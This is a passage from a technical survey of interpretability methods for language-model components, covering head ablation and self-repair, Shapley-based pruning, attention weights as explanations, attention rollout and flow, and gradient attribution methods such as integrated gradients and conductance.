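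In these simple cases, comparing the Shapley value with the loss from a single removal is enough to tell the arrangements apart. With hundreds of heads, there are far too many combinations to check.

### Self-repair

In real models, a backup head or layer may do little until another one is switched off. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model and 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge. They resample-ablated one attention layer at a time and measured how the direct contributions of later layers to the top token's logit changed. These changes restored about 70% of the lost logit for middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

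Some of the recovery came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from MLP blocks that normally lower the favoured token's logit but now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot explain the recovery.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

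$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, the part of the loss offset by changes later in the model. Researchers found self-repair for many late-layer heads in models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, these changes more than made up for the loss, so the correct token's logit was higher without the head.

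Perhaps 30% of the repair came from layer normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the final vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. On the tokens where one head of a small Pythia model contributed most, zero ablation of that head always shrank the divisor, and resample ablation did so 90.66% of the time. Zero ablation of another head could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

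A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head was doing little. McGrath and colleagues ask whether credit should go to the layer that has the effect in the intact model or to the components that compensate when it is removed. Removing components one at a time favours those without a backup. Shapley values give some credit to both the layer and its backups, because they include cases where the backups are off.

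### Shapley Head Pruning

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used Shapley values to find heads that make a multilingual model worse. They trained XLM-R, which has 144 heads, on English examples of a task and then tested it in other languages. Their procedure for each language is:

1. Take 512 labelled examples in the language, and let the model's accuracy on them be the payoff.
2. Start with all heads on and switch them off in a random order, recording how much accuracy changes each time.
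3. Stop when fewer than half of the heads remain, and begin again with a new order.
4. Stop sampling a head once its value is almost certainly positive.
5. Remove every head whose value is almost certainly negative, leaving all other parameters unchanged.

For the fourth and fifth steps they use a bound on the error of the average. After $t$ samples with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the estimate $\hat\mu$ satisfies

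$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\log(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3\log(3/\delta)}{t}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where they set $\delta = 0.1$. With 1,000 samples, the second term alone is about 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, so small effects need many samples. Stopping at half of the heads saves time and keeps the model closer to its normal state, but it gives less weight to cases where most of a head's possible backups are off.

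On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing four to nine heads raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points across 15 languages. On part-of-speech tagging, accuracy improved in six of 13 languages, and the procedure removed no heads in the other seven. The largest gain was in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads.

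Michel and colleagues' importance score measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in a gate. With the same number of heads removed, it gave 48.9% for Chinese tagging. The score ignores the direction of the response, so it cannot separate harmful heads from useful ones. However, the Shapley calculation needed about 100 times as much computation and took several days on one graphics processor.

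### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, apply LIME's idea to components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), takes one input $z$, ablates many random subsets of components and records the output each time. It then fits

$$f(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

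where $C'$ is the set of ablated components and $w_i$ is the score of component $i$. For the two interchangeable heads, an equal sample of all four on-off combinations gives each head a score of 0.5 and an intercept $b$ of 0.25. The fitted model then predicts 1.25 with both heads on, when the true score is 1. A sum of separate scores cannot represent the fact that the second head adds nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested whether COAR's scores predict the effect of new random ablations. Their main tests used image classifiers, including one with 22,720 convolution filters. When they ablated 5% of those filters at once, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs, compared with 0.34 for scores from removing one filter at a time. Fitting COAR's scores for this model took 100,000 random ablations. Shah and colleagues also report that the scores were predictive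 for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

This is a stricter test than checking whether the top-ranked components matter, because the scores have to predict results for combinations the regression never used. It doesn't solve the problem of replacement values. Shah and colleagues point out that setting weights to zero shifts a model's activations instead of removing a component, and that COAR predicts the effect of this shift.

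Far fewer runs are enough if only a few heads matter. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random sets of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems. They fitted the results with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. After 100 measurements, zeroing the five top-ranked heads lowered accuracy on the full test by 40.6 points on average, while general language ability fell by 1.0. A search that removed heads one at a time, each time choosing the head whose removal lowered accuracy most, produced a drop of 55.4 points but took 5,120 measurements. The Lasso method found important heads, but not always the most important ones.

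Both methods assume that the effects of heads roughly add up. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead fits decision trees to the masked runs and extracts interactions from the trees, whether the masked items are words, training images or heads. On general-knowledge questions, ProxySPEX allowed more heads to be removed from Llama-3.1-8B than Lasso did. But for finding five mathematics heads, Bair and colleagues' additive method did about as well with 300 measurements as ProxySPEX did with 500. Interactions seem to matter less for finding a few crucial heads than for predicting what happens when many heads are removed at once.

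### One set of techniques for words, training data and components

Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison to training data, where the aim is to find which training examples shaped a prediction. Their classification can be set out as follows:

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Hide a word | Retrain without one example | Ablate a head |
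| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | Sensitivity to a word's embedding | Similarity between the gradients of a training example and a test input | Estimated effect of changing an activation |
| Linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Shapley Head Pruning belongs in the second row, and Michel and colleagues' gate score in the third. The problem of the two interchangeable heads also appears in every column. For example, removing one of two duplicate training examples may change nothing because the model learns the same thing from the other.

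The columns differ in what removal involves. A training example can be left out entirely, but each test then requires a new training run. Hiding a word or ablating a head takes only one run of the existing model, but something has to replace the word or the head's output.

### What a head's score leaves open

A head may score high on a task without being specific to it. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing head 1.29 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered mathematics accuracy by 81.3 points, more than zeroing the five mathematics heads did. It also lowered coding accuracy by 63.4 points, and the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. The head seems to help the model produce coherent text in general, so the researchers excluded it and similar heads from their task-specific lists.

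Even a task-specific score doesn't show what a head computes. Heads 16.21 and 15.13 together account for 35 points of the drop in mathematics. An earlier study of arithmetic in the same model found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second. It found this by examining where the heads attend, which removal scores don't measure.

A single score also doesn't show which other components a head works with. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained gates with values between 0 and 1 on the heads of four Llama 3 models, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stayed high both times was helping with the task, one whose gate stayed low was interfering, and one whose gate followed the pressure was irrelevant.

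They repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. On a grammar task, between 68% and 73% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, depending on the model, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. Several different sets of heads could do the task, and whether a head mattered depended on which others were on. Results were more consistent on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were helpful in every run.

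The top-scoring heads do not make up the whole mechanism either. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model did the task poorly.

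## Attention weights as evidence about heads

Attention weights show which words a head attends to, and they require no experiment because the model computes them on every run. Removing a head shows whether the model needs it, but not which words it attends to.

### What an attention map contains

The softmax turns a head's scores $s_{ij}$, which measure how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, into attention weights:

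$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a head at the position of "good" in "not good" gives "not" a score of 2 and "good" itself a score of 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. An attention map is a grid of these weights, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. For a 20-token sentence, GPT-2 small produces 144 maps, one per head, with 210 weights each.

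An attention map therefore describes a component, but it is purely observational. It shows where the head reads from but not what it copies. Two heads with the same query and key matrices but opposite output matrices would have identical maps, even though one would add what the other subtracts. A head with an output matrix of zeros would have no effect on the answer, even if it put 0.88 of its attention on "not".

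### Grammatical heads in BERT

Attention maps provided early evidence that heads specialise. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested each of BERT's 144 heads as a grammar classifier, without further training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with human annotations of *Wall Street Journal* text. The baseline always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word. The table uses the paper's head labels, which give the layer first.

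| Relation | Best head | Accuracy of head (%) | Accuracy of baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifier and noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads follow one relation closely, but no head does well on grammar as a whole. A small classifier that Clark and colleagues trained on the weights of all the heads, together with word embeddings, found the right grammatical parent for 77% of words. Head 5-4 linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching identical words and 69% for a simple rule-based system.

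BERT's training data had no grammatical labels, so it must have learned these patterns by predicting missing words and judging whether passages belong together. However, the experiment did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on these heads. Kadem and Zheng regard attention maps as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the heads.

### Jain and Wallace's alternative weights

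Many researchers had also used attention weights to explain predictions, on the assumption that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption on models that were not transformers. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a classifier scores the average:

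$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr)$$

They first compared the weights with two other measures of word importance, gradients and the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients, where 1 means the same order, was about 0.37 on long film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup messages. Both correlations rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately. This suggests that the correlations were low largely because the BiLSTM mixes information between words. Each $h_t$ in a BiLSTM contains information from the whole text, so a weight on position $t$ applies to more than the word there.

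Next they kept the vectors fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Then, for each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts they found very different weights. In the same review, the largest weight moved from "waste" to "was".

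This is less surprising given the formula, because the prediction depends on one number, the weighted average of the terms $\theta \cdot h_t$. If three words have terms of −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1, any set of weights gives an average close to −2. The weights matter more when the terms for a few words differ greatly from the rest. In hospital discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words gave strong evidence of the diagnosis, changing the weights did change the prediction.

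### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. Trained parameters compute the attention weights, so replacing the weights on one text does not show that any model would produce the replacements. And the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They accepted the finding of weak correlations and ran four experiments of their own, also on BiLSTMs:

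- They fixed all weights to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model barely needed attention and the dataset was a poor test. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points. On short film reviews, the weights stayed similar. On summaries without a diabetes diagnosis, they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less unusual.
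- They trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, with normal accuracy, but the weights usually differed less than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search.
- They used the weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights of a model trained to differ.

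The last result is the best evidence in favour of attention. A network that never saw the BiLSTM's vectors still benefited from its weights, so the weights must carry some information about which words matter for the task. The exception was distinguishing types of anaemia, where the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often does not depend on one particular set of attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this with properly trained models, but also showed that learned weights are not arbitrary. Neither paper tested transformer heads, which are harder to interpret this way because each model has many of them and later layers process their outputs further.

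### Large weights on small vectors

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, so the size of the vector matters as much as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O$$

and measure each source's contribution by the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. With invented numbers:

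| Source | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "not" | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

In the attention map, the head puts most of its weight on the separator, a marker that BERT places at the end of each passage. But the word "not" contributes more than seven times as much to the head's output as the separator does.

Clark and colleagues found that over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator tokens. Spreading attention equally would have given each token less than 1%. They suspected that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to separators also had little effect on BERT's output.

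Kobayashi and colleagues found a mechanism for this. Across BERT's heads, the rank correlation between the weight on a separator and the length of its vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the largest weights on separators tended to fall on the shortest vectors. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but did not get smaller weights, so an attention map does not show that they contribute less. In a German–English translation model, the lengths of contributions matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

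The length of a contribution still does not measure its effect on the answer, because two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector may point in a direction that does not affect the logits in question. Applying direct logit attribution to each term $a_{ij} f(x_j)$ separately gives a signed score for the direct contribution of each source through each head. As with any use of direct logit attribution, layer normalisation introduces errors and the score omits effects through later components.

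### Attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, so a head must always attend to something. In current language models, much of the attention goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This token is usually a start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the content.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured how much of the last token's attention went to the first token and to itself. They averaged over all layers, heads and 648 pairs of short prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

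| Model | Share of attention on the first and current tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 79.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 63.9% |

In a 12-token prompt, equal attention would give these two tokens 17%. The figures combine the two, so they do not show how much went to the first token alone. Only 20% to 36% of the attention was on the other words, including "not" and "amphibian", so an average over all heads mostly reflects weights that move no information from those words. Zhou and colleagues also switched heads off by letting them attend only to these two tokens, which improved the models' answers to questions with negation.

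### Attention rollout on three tokens

Even a head that reads from the position of "good" may be picking up information about "not", because an earlier layer has already moved it there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. For each layer, they average the attention maps of all the heads into one matrix $W$ and mix it with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector upwards:

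$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(2)} A^{(1)}$$

Take a two-layer classifier that reads a classification token, "not" and "good", in that order, and predicts from the final vector of the classification token. Suppose the averaged weights in the first layer are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the classification token, (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) for "not" and (0, 0.8, 0.2) for "good". In the second layer, the classification token has the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Mixing in the identity matrix gives

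$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)}_{\text{class}} = (0.6,\; 0.1,\; 0.3)$$

Three paths lead from the final classification token back to "not", one through each position in the middle layer. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the results:

$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.26$$

The same calculation gives 0.25 for "good" and 0.49 for the classification token. In the second layer, "good" had three times the attention weight of "not", but rollout puts "not" slightly ahead because the position of "good" had attended heavily to "not" in the first layer. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also writes rollout as a sum over paths like this.

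Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the scores from raw attention and rollout with the effect of replacing each word with an "unknown" token. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they compared the scores with gradients for a sentiment task, and both methods correlated only weakly with the gradients (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

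### How rollout merges the heads

Rollout first averages the heads' attention weights, which discards the differences between heads. Suppose the second layer of the example has two heads. The classification token's weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in head A and (0, 0, 1) in head B, which average to the (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) used above. The rollout scores would be the same if both heads had the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6).

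Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version for single heads, which uses one head's weights in the layer of interest and averages over heads in the layers below. It gives the following scores:

| | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Head B | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary rollout | 0.26 | 0.25 |

This version separates A from B, but it cannot show which first-layer head moved "not" to the position of "good". It also cannot show what either head writes, because rollout does not use the value vectors or the MLP blocks and always assigns the residual stream a share of one half.

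Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in models that read from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it stays there. Each additional layer that rollout traces back through can therefore only increase the first token's share. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias, which attention sinks make worse, and recommended correcting for it.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

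Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the entries of $A$ as the capacities of pipes. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final classification token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example the flow for "not" is

$$\min(0.6, 0.1) + \min(0.1, 0.8) + \min(0.3, 0.4) = 0.5$$

| Token | Raw attention in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
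|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| "not" | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With more layers, paths share connections, and calculating attention flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments because it was too slow. On the verb task, flow matched the effect of replacing words better than rollout did in the middle layers (0.70 against 0.51 in layer 3). In the last layer, the two methods did about equally well.

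Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved a link to game theory. The players are tokens in a single layer, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the total flow that passes through the tokens in $S$. The algorithm computes the flow only once, for the whole network. Blocking token $i$ then removes its own outflow $|f_o(i)|$ and leaves the other tokens' flow unchanged, so for every $S$ without $i$,

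$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = |f_o(i)|$$

The difference token $i$ makes is the same in every order of adding the tokens, so its average over all orders, the Shapley value, is $|f_o(i)|$. The proof fails for tokens in different layers, because blocking one would change the flow through another.

The result does not show that attention flow faithfully explains the prediction, because the payoff is an amount of flow calculated from attention weights, not the model's output. The proof also concerns one joint flow, while Abnar and Zuidema calculate each word's flow separately. In the example, the separate flows add up to 1.7, but a joint flow can send at most 1.0 out of the classification token. The joint flow can also be routed so that "not" carries anything from 0 to 0.5 of it without changing the total, so the word's Shapley value depends on which solution the algorithm finds.

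Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that raw attention weights and rollout scores cannot be Shapley values. Their proof assumes that when a token is absent, the attention it received goes to the other tokens. If the weights stay fixed instead, and the payoff is defined as their sum, each weight is its own Shapley value. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* uses a payoff of this kind and notes that the Shapley formula then changes at most the scale. Being a Shapley value therefore guarantees little unless the payoff is worth explaining.

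### Combining heads with fixed or learned weights

That study also tested how well attention-based scores identify the words that BERT's predictions depend on. On sentences from film reviews, scores based only on the classification token's attention reached a comprehensiveness of 0.134, compared with 0.219 for SHAP and 0.070 for random scores. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, which is a gradient method, reached 0.227. On longer reviews, this version beat SHAP on comprehensiveness (0.236 against 0.178) but did worse on sufficiency (0.208 against 0.179, where lower is better). It needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it averages over all heads and layers, so its scores describe words rather than individual heads or layers.

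Mihaila kept the heads separate and trained a small network, ExpNet, to combine them. For each token, ExpNet receives two attention weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification token to that token and one in the other direction. Mihaila trained it on words that people or a language model had marked as important in two tasks, and tested it on human-marked words from a third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with those human-marked test words. The integrated gradients method adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.

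| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged over heads | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

Rollout did much worse than random choice on film reviews, and random choice beat every existing method on grammatical errors. The comparison favours ExpNet somewhat, because it could mark a different number of words in each text, while the existing methods had to mark a fixed number. On a measure that uses only word rankings, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks. ExpNet also learned to imitate annotators, so its scores are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

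Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead trained on the model's own behaviour. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a piece of the input $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that $s$ receives from that head while the model writes its answer. To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, hid random halves of the input 32 times for each, and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted these changes. Training costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients then work on new texts.

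On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 predicted the effect of removing text better than gradients or attention averaged over all heads. It did about as well as a LIME-style linear model fitted separately to each example, which needs at least 32 runs per explanation, whereas AT2 scores a new example in less than half the time of one run. Its advantage over averaged attention was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked poorly. Some heads' weights are evidently much better guides to the important words than others.

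AT2's coefficients therefore rank heads by how well their attention predicts the effect of hiding text. Training never switches off a head, so a head could get a high coefficient because it attends to the same words as another head that affects the output. If two heads had identical attention maps, the data could not determine how to divide the coefficient between them.

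## Gradients and relevance propagation, from words to layers and heads

Attention weights show which positions a head draws information from, but they leave out everything the model does afterwards, which gradients take into account. The gradient of an output with respect to a number in the model is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes these rates for every number in the model in one backward pass, so the same pass can yield scores for words, layers or heads, depending on which rates one keeps.

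### Saliency and gradient times input

The simplest gradient explanation, called saliency, scores a word by the size of the output's gradient with respect to the word's embedding. The score measures how sensitive the output is to the word, but not whether the word raises or lowers the output. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products to give each word a signed score. In a linear model, each product is a feature's coefficient times its value, which is exactly what the feature contributes to the output.

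In a non-linear model, gradient times input can give a score that is too small or too large. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the first error with $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, or saturates. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although the output would be 0 without it. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) shows the opposite error with a function that stays at 0 until $x$ passes 10 and then rises. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, but gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 10.1.

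Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes describe a basic check for such methods, which replaces the trained weights with random ones and tests whether the explanation changes. Plain gradients pass, but guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method for images, produces similar pictures for trained and random networks, so they cannot reflect much of what the network learned.

### Integrated gradients

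Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and gives feature $i$ the score

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. The method averages the gradient along this path and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

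The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). On the path, $x_1 = 2\alpha$ and $x_2 = 3\alpha$, and the gradient with respect to each feature is the value of the other:

$$\text{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

The total is 6, the same as the output. Gradient times input uses only the gradients at the end of the path, 3 and 2, and gives 2 × 3 = 6 for one feature and 3 × 2 = 6 for the other. These add up to 12 because each feature gets credit for the whole product.

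In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so if their total is far from this value, the calculation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation model because the model was highly non-linear.

The scores also depend on the baseline and the path. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, which do not correspond to any real text. Bau Lab lists padding tokens, mask tokens and average embeddings as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores greatly. Points between the baseline and the input do not correspond to real words either, so one variant follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words.

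The straight line has a mathematical justification, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that each proof of this kind applies only to a class of methods chosen in advance. Shapley values, which average over many paths, also give such features equal scores but can differ from integrated gradients. For example, if a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the baseline is all zeros, integrated gradients assign the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each feature half.

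### Equal functions have equal gradients

Unlike LIME, these methods need the model's weights, but their word scores still don't provide information about heads. A gradient with respect to the input depends only on the function the model computes. In the earlier twin models, one head writes $h$ in model 1, while two heads each write $h/2$ in model 2. Both models produce the same output for every possible embedding vector, including those between real words, so saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients give identical word scores for both.

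To separate the twins, one has to take the derivative with respect to something inside the model. The gate $\xi_h$ that multiplies a head's output is a convenient choice. By the chain rule, the gradient at an open gate is

$$\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi_h}\right|_{\xi_h = 1} = \text{head}_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial\, \text{head}_h(x)}$$

This is gradient times activation, which applies gradient times input to internal activations. If $h$ affects the score only through its direct contribution of −1.5, the gates of heads A and B get −1.5 and 0 in model 1, and −0.75 each in model 2. One backward pass scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, whereas removing them one at a time takes 144 runs. Michel and colleagues' importance score is a version of this gradient.

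### Conductance and layer-wise integrated gradients

Gate gradients can saturate just as input gradients can. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, therefore extended integrated gradients to hidden units. They define the conductance of a unit $y$ as

$$\text{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

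Conductance is the part of the integrated gradients that flows through the unit. The first factor in the integral is how strongly the output responds to the unit, and the second is how strongly the unit responds to the input. Suppose $y = 2x$ and the output equals $y$ up to a maximum of 1. At $x = 1$ the output has stopped rising, so gradient times activation is zero. Conductance includes the earlier part of the path, where the output was still rising, so it attributes the full output change of 1 to $y$.

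Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations follow as the input changes, so standard gradient software can compute it. Layer-wise integrated gradients usually follow a simpler, straight line from the layer's baseline activations to its actual ones. The two methods can disagree because hidden activations rarely move in a straight line when the input does, and the line may include states the model never produces.

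The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ if everything reaching the output passes through that layer. In a transformer, this is true of the whole residual stream at a given depth but not of one layer's heads, because the stream also carries information past them. Completeness also gives the stream's scores the same total at every depth if the baseline activations come from the baseline input, so the totals cannot show which layer matters most. The distribution of credit across token positions does change with depth, and by the later layers a position may hold information from several words.

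Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with the effect of removing convolution filters (units that detect local patterns) one at a time. They used an image classifier and a sentiment classifier, neither of which is a transformer. The table shows the correlation between each score and the effect of removal, averaged over 100 inputs.

| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
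| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient times activation did best, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute to the test, since removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. The product $x_1 x_2$ shows how the scores can differ. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, as gradient times input predicts, while integrated gradients assign $x_1$ only 3 because they split the joint effect between the two features. Both scores can be correct, because the first predicts the effect of removing a single feature and the second divides the total output among the features. On a different test, classifying images using only five selected filters, the filters selected by conductance gave higher accuracy (68.9% against 56.9%).

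In the sentiment classifier, three filters had high conductance for "not good" in the sentence "this is not good". Dhamdhere and colleagues then searched about 4,000 sentences for others in which these filters had high conductance. Most of those they found contained a negation or a weakened statement, with a few errors. The conductance scores identified the filters, but the evidence about their function came from the example sentences.

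*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) later applied the method of Shrikumar and colleagues to transformers that rank search results. Apollo Research has also used integrated gradients between layers to measure how strongly two features interact, but notes in its explanation of the method that this measure does not describe what the interaction computes.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

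Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below, and so on towards the input. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the layer above, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

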